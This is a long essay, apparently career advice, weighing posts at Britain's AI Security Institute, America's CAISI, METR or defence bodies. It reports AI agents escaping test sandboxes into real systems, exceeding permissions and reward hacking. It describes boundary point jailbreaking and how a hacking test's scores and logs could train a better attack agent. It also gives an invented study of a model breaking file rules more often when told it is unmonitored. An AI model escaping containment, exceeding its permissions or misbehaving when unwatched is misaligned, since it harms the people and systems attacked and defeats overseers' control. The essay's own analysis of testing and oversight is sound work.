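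AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after the alert. It admitted that it had lacked the right monitoring and had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. It also named the two companies whose models were involved, although it depends on both for access. CAISI, by contrast, had largely stopped publishing by the autumn.

This is decent evidence of independence, with some reservations. AISI could hardly have kept the matter secret, because GitHub, the maintainer and other affected people already knew. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed incidents of their own in late July, so AISI was not the first to be embarrassed. The report also contains some flattering language, such as the claim that this was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", but AISI's general security monitoring uncovered it afterwards, and the test itself had no way to detect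 it.

The later work is more persuasive than the first report. In October, AISI (2026) published its investigation of the model's behaviour alongside Anthropic's, and the technical paper reports results unwelcome to both organisations. AISI also planned an outside review by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. That review matters because AISI was otherwise investigating itself.

### The letter of 29 November

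AISI's warning to the prime minister that AI could outrun human control went beyond the results of any single test. De Zoete and Burnikell based it partly on AI companies' use of AI to build their next models. They thought "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months", The Straits Times reported.

The next day, Burnham read from the letter before a parliamentary committee. He told the committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, but added that he didn't want to be alarmist and that it was not "all doom". De Zoete and Burnikell's full text appeared on the government's website that afternoon.

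His main response was to seek a G20 compact on AI while Britain holds the group's presidency in 2027, based on principles that include human control, transparency and independent checks on how companies develop AI. He accepted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. His office said he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November and planned to speak to the head of OpenAI.

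This episode is the best evidence that AISI's work on loss of control reaches the top of government, because a warning from two civil servants became a public statement by the prime minister in one day. It is weaker evidence of independence. The calls to the companies came before the date on the letter, and the letter supported a G20 plan that Burnham already had, so the prime minister's office probably knew it was coming and was glad to publish it. A letter warning that the government's own use of AI was unsafe would be a harder test of independence.

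The Straits Times' account of the hearing mentions no new money or legal powers for AISI, and nothing about the armed forces. The prime minister is responsible for the armed forces as well as G20 diplomacy, so the warning reached someone who could act on it within the military. There is no public information on whether he passed it to the Ministry of Defence.

### CAISI's record

CAISI's mandate and published work concentrate much more on human adversaries.

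| Where CAISI's work appears | Risks named or tested |
|---|---|
| Lutnick's instructions, June 2025 | Cyber attack, biological and chemical weapons, backdoors and covert behaviour in adversaries' systems |
| The TRAINS Taskforce | Nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological dangers, cyber attack, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities |
| Reports on DeepSeek's models | Hijacking by planted instructions, jailbreaks, misleading political narratives |
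| Reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 | Help with cyber attacks and sensitive biology, hijacking, hacking ability |
| DualChem, with Scale AI | Chemistry that could serve harmful purposes |
| The Agent Security team | Hijacking and reward hacking |

In nearly every row, the danger starts with a person who wants to do harm. Hijacking is a partial exception, because the agent acts against its user, but only after an attacker has planted instructions for it. Reward hacking is the clearest exception, because it involves no attacker. Mythos 5's conduct in July was a related but much more serious fault.

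The methods for finding covert behaviour in Chinese models could also help CAISI study loss of control in American ones, though its mandate does not require this work.

CAISI may still be studying loss of control in private, since most of its evaluations are unpublished. In 2024 its predecessor tested how well a Claude model could do software and AI development, which bears on self-improvement, and CAISI may well have continued that work. But an applicant who cares mainly about loss of control can't check this from outside.

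### The senators' request

Two senators wanted CAISI to do more of this work openly. On 13 October Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, and Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Johnson 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

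Their argument started from recent incidents in which models had got out of test environments and into real companies' and governments' systems. The senators cited revelations that hundreds of such incidents at OpenAI, and possibly "tens of thousands", might have gone unnoticed by its staff for months. They asked for three main things:

- CAISI should lead the writing of measurable standards for AI safety and security. These should cover agents that escape from testing, get into outside systems or exceed their permissions.
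- CAISI, the national laboratories and the Energy Department should become federal testing sites. They would test models for escape from sandboxes and "other autonomous rule-breaking behavior", as well as for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
- Universities, independent research organisations and qualified companies should be able to test models too.

The last request addresses a problem that Chris Painter, METR's president, had described to Congress in September. OpenAI had invited METR to investigate one of its incidents, and OpenAI decides who can see its unreleased models. Nondisclosure agreements also limit what such investigators can publish. Painter added that AI systems now do much of the monitoring of other AI systems, because agents work too fast and in too many places for people to watch them. AISI's December results give reason to doubt that this monitoring is reliable.

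The letter shows that two influential members of Congress, one from each party, didn't think CAISI's existing effort on escape and rule-breaking was enough. It doesn't prove that CAISI had no tests for them, since senators often ask for more of something an agency already does.

### Whether the security label helps

One view is that the word "security" protects research on loss of control. A budget for stopping rogue agents from breaking into hospitals is easier to defend than one for "AI safety", which Lutnick had associated with censorship. Several things fit this view. AISI's output on the subject grew after the renaming, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped it recover from the July incident. Cantwell and Rounds used a letter about cybersecurity to ask for tests of escaping agents. In October, Narayan, the AI minister, promised "machines that leave us, human beings, in charge"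 in a speech about keeping the country safe.

The opposite view is that the label steers attention towards dangers that involve a human enemy. CAISI's record fits this view quite well, as does the list of crimes and weapons that Kyle gave in Munich. AISI's record could fit a subtler version. Much of its recent work on loss of control is about behaviour that resembles an intrusion, such as escaping from a sandbox, attacking a software project or getting past a monitor. These problems are important, and they are also the ones a cyber agency finds easiest to understand. Researchers who worry about people gradually handing decisions to systems they can't check may find less interest in their work. The Alignment Project partly addresses this by funding alignment research directly.

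Each institute's freedom to choose its own work probably affected its loss-of-control research more than its name did. AISI and CAISI adopted similar security language within four months of each other but then diverged, so the language alone can't explain the difference. AISI already had people working on loss of control, wrote its own research agenda and had about eight times as much money. CAISI got a list of tasks from a cabinet secretary who wanted "demonstrable" risks.

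The models also became more capable. In early 2025 few agents could attack a stranger's software project on their own, so much of the work on loss of control was about future risks. By August 2026 AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all reported real incidents, and any competent testing body would have given the subject more time. An institute still called the AI Safety Institute might have done just as much of this research, or more.

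The incidents also weaken the case for leaving loss of control out of CAISI's work, since a danger that has already reached real companies is "demonstrable" by any ordinary meaning of Lutnick's word. Administration officials will decide whether to read it that way, and they have not answered the senators in public. Loss-of-control research is more secure in Britain, but it depends on ministers' interest and AISI's own choices. No law requires the institute to do this research, and a run of serious cyber attacks by people could still draw the same staff away from it.

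## Arguments for and against taking such a post

Much of the public case for working at one of these institutes comes from Geoffrey Irving, who led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist. He is not a neutral source, since he recruited for AISI while he worked there and kept recommending it after he decided to leave in 2026. But he has worked for developers, a government and now a nonprofit, and has publicly changed his mind about what each is good for.

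### Why a researcher might join

Irving's *Why I joined AISI* gives two main reasons for the move. Safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to understand the risks in time to coordinate, and people who could do technical work close to policy were even scarcer than safety researchers in general. All but one of the many people he asked for advice thought AISI was the better choice. The move was also a personal relief, because safety work at a company speeds up AI as well as making it safer. He thought that tradeoff was often worth making but found it "uneasy to live in day to day".

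Two years later Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that many safety researchers at AI companies should leave and join governments. The companies already employ a lot of them, so one more adds less there than in a government. He accepted that it would probably be bad if they all left at once. The argument also depends on seniority, because AISI finds it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior ones. A senior researcher may fill a post that would otherwise stay open, whereas a recent graduate may mostly displace another good applicant.

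Others argue that governments need this expertise whatever one thinks of their plans. *On the US AI Safety Institute*, in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls measuring catastrophic AI risks "obviously a government function". Tantum Collins, who worked on AI policy at the White House, said in 80,000 Hours' *Tantum Collins on what he’s learned as an AI policy insider* that some worries about existential risk fit existing national-security priorities fairly well.

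These are good reasons for a state to employ technical staff, but they don't show that someone who objects to war should take the job. A pacifist could reply that an army wants aligned AI mainly so that its weapons respond correctly to commands. That is a fair objection, but turning down a post does little to address it, because an army can read published alignment research wherever its author works. The objection is stronger against unpublished work that a security agency has requested.

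Access to information and AI models is another common reason to join. Irving put closeness to national security first among AISI's advantages over a company, because some of the information needed to judge AI risks comes only from security agencies. Rob Reich, who used to work at the American institute, said in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that companies had agreed to give early access to their models mainly so that the government could test for national-security dangers. If so, researchers can't easily get that access without doing security work.

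Access to the newest models now matters less to Irving than it once did. In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave, he recalled believing that most of the safety work he wanted to do belonged inside a company, with its newest models and huge computing resources. He now calls this "a bad take". Some research needs those things, but he found far more scope for independent work than he had expected, and he left to found a nonprofit, Resolution. He moved for family reasons, so his departure isn't evidence against AISI. But his change of mind weakens the case for joining mainly to see new models. The White House also managed to interrupt AISI's access in September, which weakens that case further.

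### How much influence staff have

Irving's most specific argument about influence is that "sometimes governments only listen to governments". When AISI took its own research to another government together with findings from METR or Apollo Research, two independent evaluators, officials paid more attention than they would have if the evaluators had come alone.

He also gives examples from Britain. Within days of arriving, he advised on the wording of the commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and AISI's results on Anthropic's Mythos model later got wide attention in several governments. He says a lot more happens behind the scenes, which may well be true, but applicants can't check it.

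None of Irving's examples is a military decision. In March 2026, while still in his post, he said in Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* that national-security officials usually accept that AI risks exist but have other risks that are "on fire right now". A researcher who joins to influence those officials will probably have to compete for their time more than argue with them.

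The American record is less encouraging. Transformer reported that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the June export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and in the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The export controls came out of a struggle among people who had influence with the president, including his chief of staff and the treasury secretary. CAISI had little role even though its own department, Commerce, formally made that decision. Institute staff usually have to persuade someone else to act, since nearly all such institutes are, as Christina Knight told Lawfare, government-backed scientific offices and not regulators.

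### Who pays, and who gives the orders

A civil servant's salary doesn't depend on whether a model is released on time. Irving thinks that most people at AI companies mean well but that market forces constantly push them to put speed before caution. He also blames "a dose of groupthink" for the companies' narrow range of safety strategies.

Public pay removes only one kind of dependence, though. An institute still needs developers to lend it models, and many of its staff came from those companies and could earn more by going back. Its staff also become dependent on ministers. Irving told Cognitive Revolution that AISI adjusts to ministers' priorities and is not formally insulated from politics. He added that this had not stopped the institute from working on what it thought important, because two successive governments had supported it well. A future government could be less sympathetic.

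### The safety co-option argument

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) makes the most developed case against this kind of work. Khlaaf and West both work at the AI Now Institute, which had already warned about superficial scrutiny when AISI changed its name. They argue that AI companies and AI safety groups have replaced an older, stricter idea of safety with a vaguer one, and that armed forces may approve bad systems as a result. They do not argue that armed forces should do without safety experts.

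Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, distinguished the job of technical experts, who estimate how likely a system is to hurt people, from that of society, which decides through its elected bodies and regulators how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people already accept in daily life.

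Once there is a limit, engineers have to show that a particular system, used in a particular place, stays within it. One common scale grades safety equipment by how often it fails when needed, from up to one time in ten at the lowest grade to at most one time in 10,000 at the highest.

Nobody has agreed such limits for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that developers and safety groups have used their own judgements instead, and described them in terms that make them sound like established engineering. In engineering, a "safety case" shows that a system meets a target set by someone else, but Google DeepMind's safety framework uses one to produce the target. "Red-teaming" in security means staging an attack on an organisation to see whether it notices and responds, whereas in AI it usually means trying prompts until a model produces something harmful.

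An officer who has to approve a system may assume from these words that the usual standards apply. Khlaaf and West compare this with aviation, where a regulator certifies a specific aircraft design rather than "vehicles" in general. By the same logic, a high score on general tests can't show that a model is fit to translate intercepted calls. They cite the Israeli military's use of such models for that purpose in Gaza, despite evidence that the models handle Arabic poorly. A mistranslation can then affect every later step in choosing a target.

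The critics offer little evidence against AISI itself. They mention it once, as taking a similar approach to a Pentagon task force that tested models' general capabilities instead of applying the military's own methods, and they cite only the February 2025 press release and an AISI post about safety cases. AISI had said in 2023 that it would not declare any system safe, and testing whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent does not amount to claiming that the model is ready for battle. But a procurement officer who wants to buy a model could easily treat an impressive score in cyber or science as a sign of general quality, and AISI can't control that.

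Safety researchers also agree with Khlaaf and West more than the argument over words suggests. Irving told Cognitive Revolution that current methods won't deliver "a lot of nines" and that the layers of protection could all fail for the same reason. Engineers count reliability in nines, so two nines means 99% and four means 99.99%. The highest grade on their scale requires four. A tester who reported Irving's view to a defence ministry would support Khlaaf and West's conclusion that these models are not ready for critical military work.

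In their April 2025 paper, Khlaaf and West treated the danger of models acting on their own as speculative and mostly separate from safety in use. Since then, agents have attacked real people and systems during tests, so a safety engineer would now have to list disobedience among the hazards. This makes alignment research more relevant to the kind of safety Khlaaf and West defend and gives armies another reason to be careful.

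### Lending a good name

A related objection is that respected safety researchers make military AI look more responsible than it is. Some people in the communities these researchers come from feel strongly about this. In February 2026, after OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, Nick (2026), in the forum post *OpenAI from Non-profit to deal with the U.S. Department of War*, called on 80,000 Hours to stop advertising jobs at the company. Another forum member replied with a link to 80,000 Hours' 2015 list of the most harmful jobs, which ranked weapons research sixth.

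Testing models for a government is very different from selling them to an army, so the complaint doesn't fully apply. But a government can point to its well-staffed institute when critics ask about its wider plans for military AI, even if the institute has no part in those plans. The staff's reputation can also do good by making a critical report harder to dismiss, but only if the institute can publish the report or get it to someone with a reason to act.

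### What staff can say in public

Khlaaf and West warn that company secrecy and military classification together shield AI systems from independent scrutiny. However, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates AISI's accountability as "adequate" because the institute publishes its evaluations, its testing software and a report on trends. The paper also argues that the change from "safety" to "security" gave the people affected by AI less opportunity to challenge how governments handle it. CAISI would presumably score much lower on accountability now that it has stopped publishing.

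An institute can be open about its research while its staff stay guarded about their opinions. In the March interview Irving declined, as a civil servant, to put a number on the chance of catastrophe. He also wouldn't give a timeline for AI progress, say how long AISI gets to test a model, or compare British and American politics in any detail. In August, after leaving, he told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow down frontier AI was "now", or some time in the past. He may already have held that view in March, when his post would have made it hard to express.

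Staff can still publish technical work. An AISI advert, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, offers "opportunities for external publication" in a job that also involves working with national-security officials. But staff are restricted in saying publicly what governments should do about their results. Someone good at private persuasion may lose little by this, since they can give ministers the same advice directly, but a natural campaigner would lose a lot.

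### How a test becomes a tool

A researcher who never works on weapons can still build something that helps the people who do. One example is a simulated company network like the one the two institutes used to test Kimi K3, in which an agent has to complete a 32-step attack. The test consists of the network, a script that records how far the agent gets, software that gives the model its tools, and a log of every attempt.

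A team that wanted a better hacking tool could use all of these:

1. Run several models on the network and choose the one that gets furthest.
2. Read the logs to find where it gets stuck. If most attempts end at step 17 because the agent can't turn one stolen password into wider access, the team knows what to work on.
3. Change the instructions or add a tool, run the test again, and keep the change if the agent gets further.
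4. Use the script's score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.

The first three steps are also part of honest testing, as AISI's work on its own hacking agent shows. Irving told Cognitive Revolution that getting a model to show a dangerous ability is very similar to getting it to perform well on any other task. In the later interview, he said AI companies can keep improving their models' capabilities "because we can measure them". A good measure of a dangerous ability also makes that ability easier to improve.

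Research on safeguards has a similar problem. In early 2026 AISI published a technique called boundary point jailbreaking, which automatically finds strings of nonsense that get past a model's defences. A string that works on one model won't work on the next, but the technique can find a new one. The knowledge developers need to defend against the technique is also what someone would need to use it. AISI usually tells developers about flaws before publishing, which gives them a head start.

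Tests of obedience could also have military uses, although they look safer. In its replays of the July incident, AISI measured whether an agent would stop when it learned that its target was a real person and off limits. An army could use the same kind of test to make an autonomous weapon follow its orders. Many people would welcome that because it might spare bystanders, but a pacifist might see it as helping to build a better weapon.

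Institutes can limit these uses by keeping the tasks private, publishing scores without the logs, and restricting who gets a copy of the improved agent. A researcher can argue for such limits but can't enforce them, because the employer controls the work and can change its policy after the researcher has left. Nobody can take back a tool that is already public, such as AISI's testing software, Inspect.

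The usual reply is that an intelligence agency has its own hackers and can build its own practice networks, so a civilian test adds little. This is probably true of simple tests, but it is less convincing for the best ones, since AISI's agent once had the highest known score on a public set of hacking exercises.

### An independent evaluator or a defence post

The two main alternatives to a post at an institute are a job at METR, a nonprofit that stands further from the state, and a post in a defence body, within the armed forces' own organisation.

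| | Independent evaluator, such as METR | Defence body |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Public models, and unreleased ones that developers choose to lend; little or no classified information | The military's own systems, data and plans, and the models it has bought |
| Publication | Free in principle, but nondisclosure agreements can restrict reports on unreleased models | Only with official permission; much of the work stays secret |
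| Influence | Developers, journalists and legislators directly; other governments often through an institute | Colleagues who buy, test or use the system |
| Freedom to leave | As in most jobs, though promises to developers may outlast the post | Civilian staff can resign, but the duty of secrecy continues |

METR's staff don't have to follow a minister's priorities, and they can say in public what they think governments should do. Their main weakness is that they depend on developers. They also have less standing with governments, if Irving is right about who governments listen to. An evaluator and an institute can partly make up for each other's weaknesses if the evaluator produces the evidence and the institute takes it to officials. But they also compete, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri list American nonprofits among AISI's growing competition.

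Khlaaf and West's argument supports taking a defence post. They want armed forces to keep their own methods of checking that a system meets its specification and does its job in realistic conditions. Military staff are best placed to do this because they know what the system is for. Someone who accepts that critique and doesn't object to weapons work might do more good in a defence test office than at AISI, but they would be helping to decide when a weapon is ready to use. Such offices can also lose political support, as the Pentagon's did when Hegseth cut its staff by about half.

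People can resign from any of these jobs, but anyone who held a clearance, at an institute or a defence body, still has to keep the secrets. Arrangements that were temporary from the start are easier to leave. NIST says CAISI will offer guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits as well as ordinary jobs. A guest could learn how CAISI works without giving up a university post, though probably without seeing the most sensitive projects.

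### A hypothetical finding

This case and its numbers are invented. A researcher is testing an unreleased American model that can run as an agent on office computers. She gives it the same task 400 times and forbids it to open certain files. In half of the runs, her instructions include a note that staff review the logs, and in the other half, a note that logging is switched off. The model opens the forbidden files in 4 of the 200 runs (2%) when told that staff review the logs, and in 28 of the 200 (14%) when told that logging is off.

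The gap is 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 17, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the model may have behaved differently because "logging is off" implied that the rule no longer mattered. She therefore runs a third version, specifying that logging is off and the rule still applies, and the model misbehaves almost as often. An army would want to know this because the model could pass its acceptance tests and then behave worse on a network that appeared to be unmonitored.

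If a safety researcher at AISI finds a result, her team and the research leaders hear about it first, followed by the developer. Ministers could know about it within days, since AISI's vice-chair advises the government's AI Taskforce. AISI could also include it in briefings to the National Cyber Security Centre and other security partners. The Ministry of Defence is less certain to hear, because its known channel to AISI concerns chemical and biological weapons, and someone would have to decide to contact it.

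The AI Security Institute (AISI) could probably publish the finding, perhaps holding back the exact scenarios so that developers couldn't simply train their models to pass. It did something similar with its October investigation of Mythos 5. The most likely obstacle is a request to wait, for instance if ministers were negotiating for access to the next model that month. The developer could retrain the model or delay its release, and departments could tighten the monitoring of their own agents, but AISI couldn't make them. If she thought her managers were burying the result, she could complain under the Civil Service Code, and ultimately to the independent Civil Service Commission, but that would not give her permission to publish it herself.

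At CAISI, the news might reach the military sooner because the Pentagon and the National Security Agency belong to the TRAINS Taskforce, as NIST notes. The White House would probably hear it too, given the informal reporting that PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described. The Pentagon could then suspend its use of the model or require human checks, and the White House could press the developer to hold back the release.

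Under the 2026 restrictions, the public would probably learn nothing. If nobody acted, the researcher could go to Congress or an inspector general. Federal law protects some employees who report a serious danger to public safety, but it would not protect her if she gave classified results to a journalist. In her trial year, she would also put her job at considerable risk.

At an independent evaluator, perhaps only the researcher's colleagues and the developer would know of her finding at first. The evaluator's agreement with the developer, signed before the test, would determine what she could publish. If the developer objected, she could wait for the model's release, repeat the experiment on the public version and publish the result. The public version might behave differently, and customers would already be using it by then. But journalists, legislators and those customers could read the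 result, and other researchers could check it. Her best way to reach a defence ministry might be through AISI, if the agreement allowed her to share the finding.
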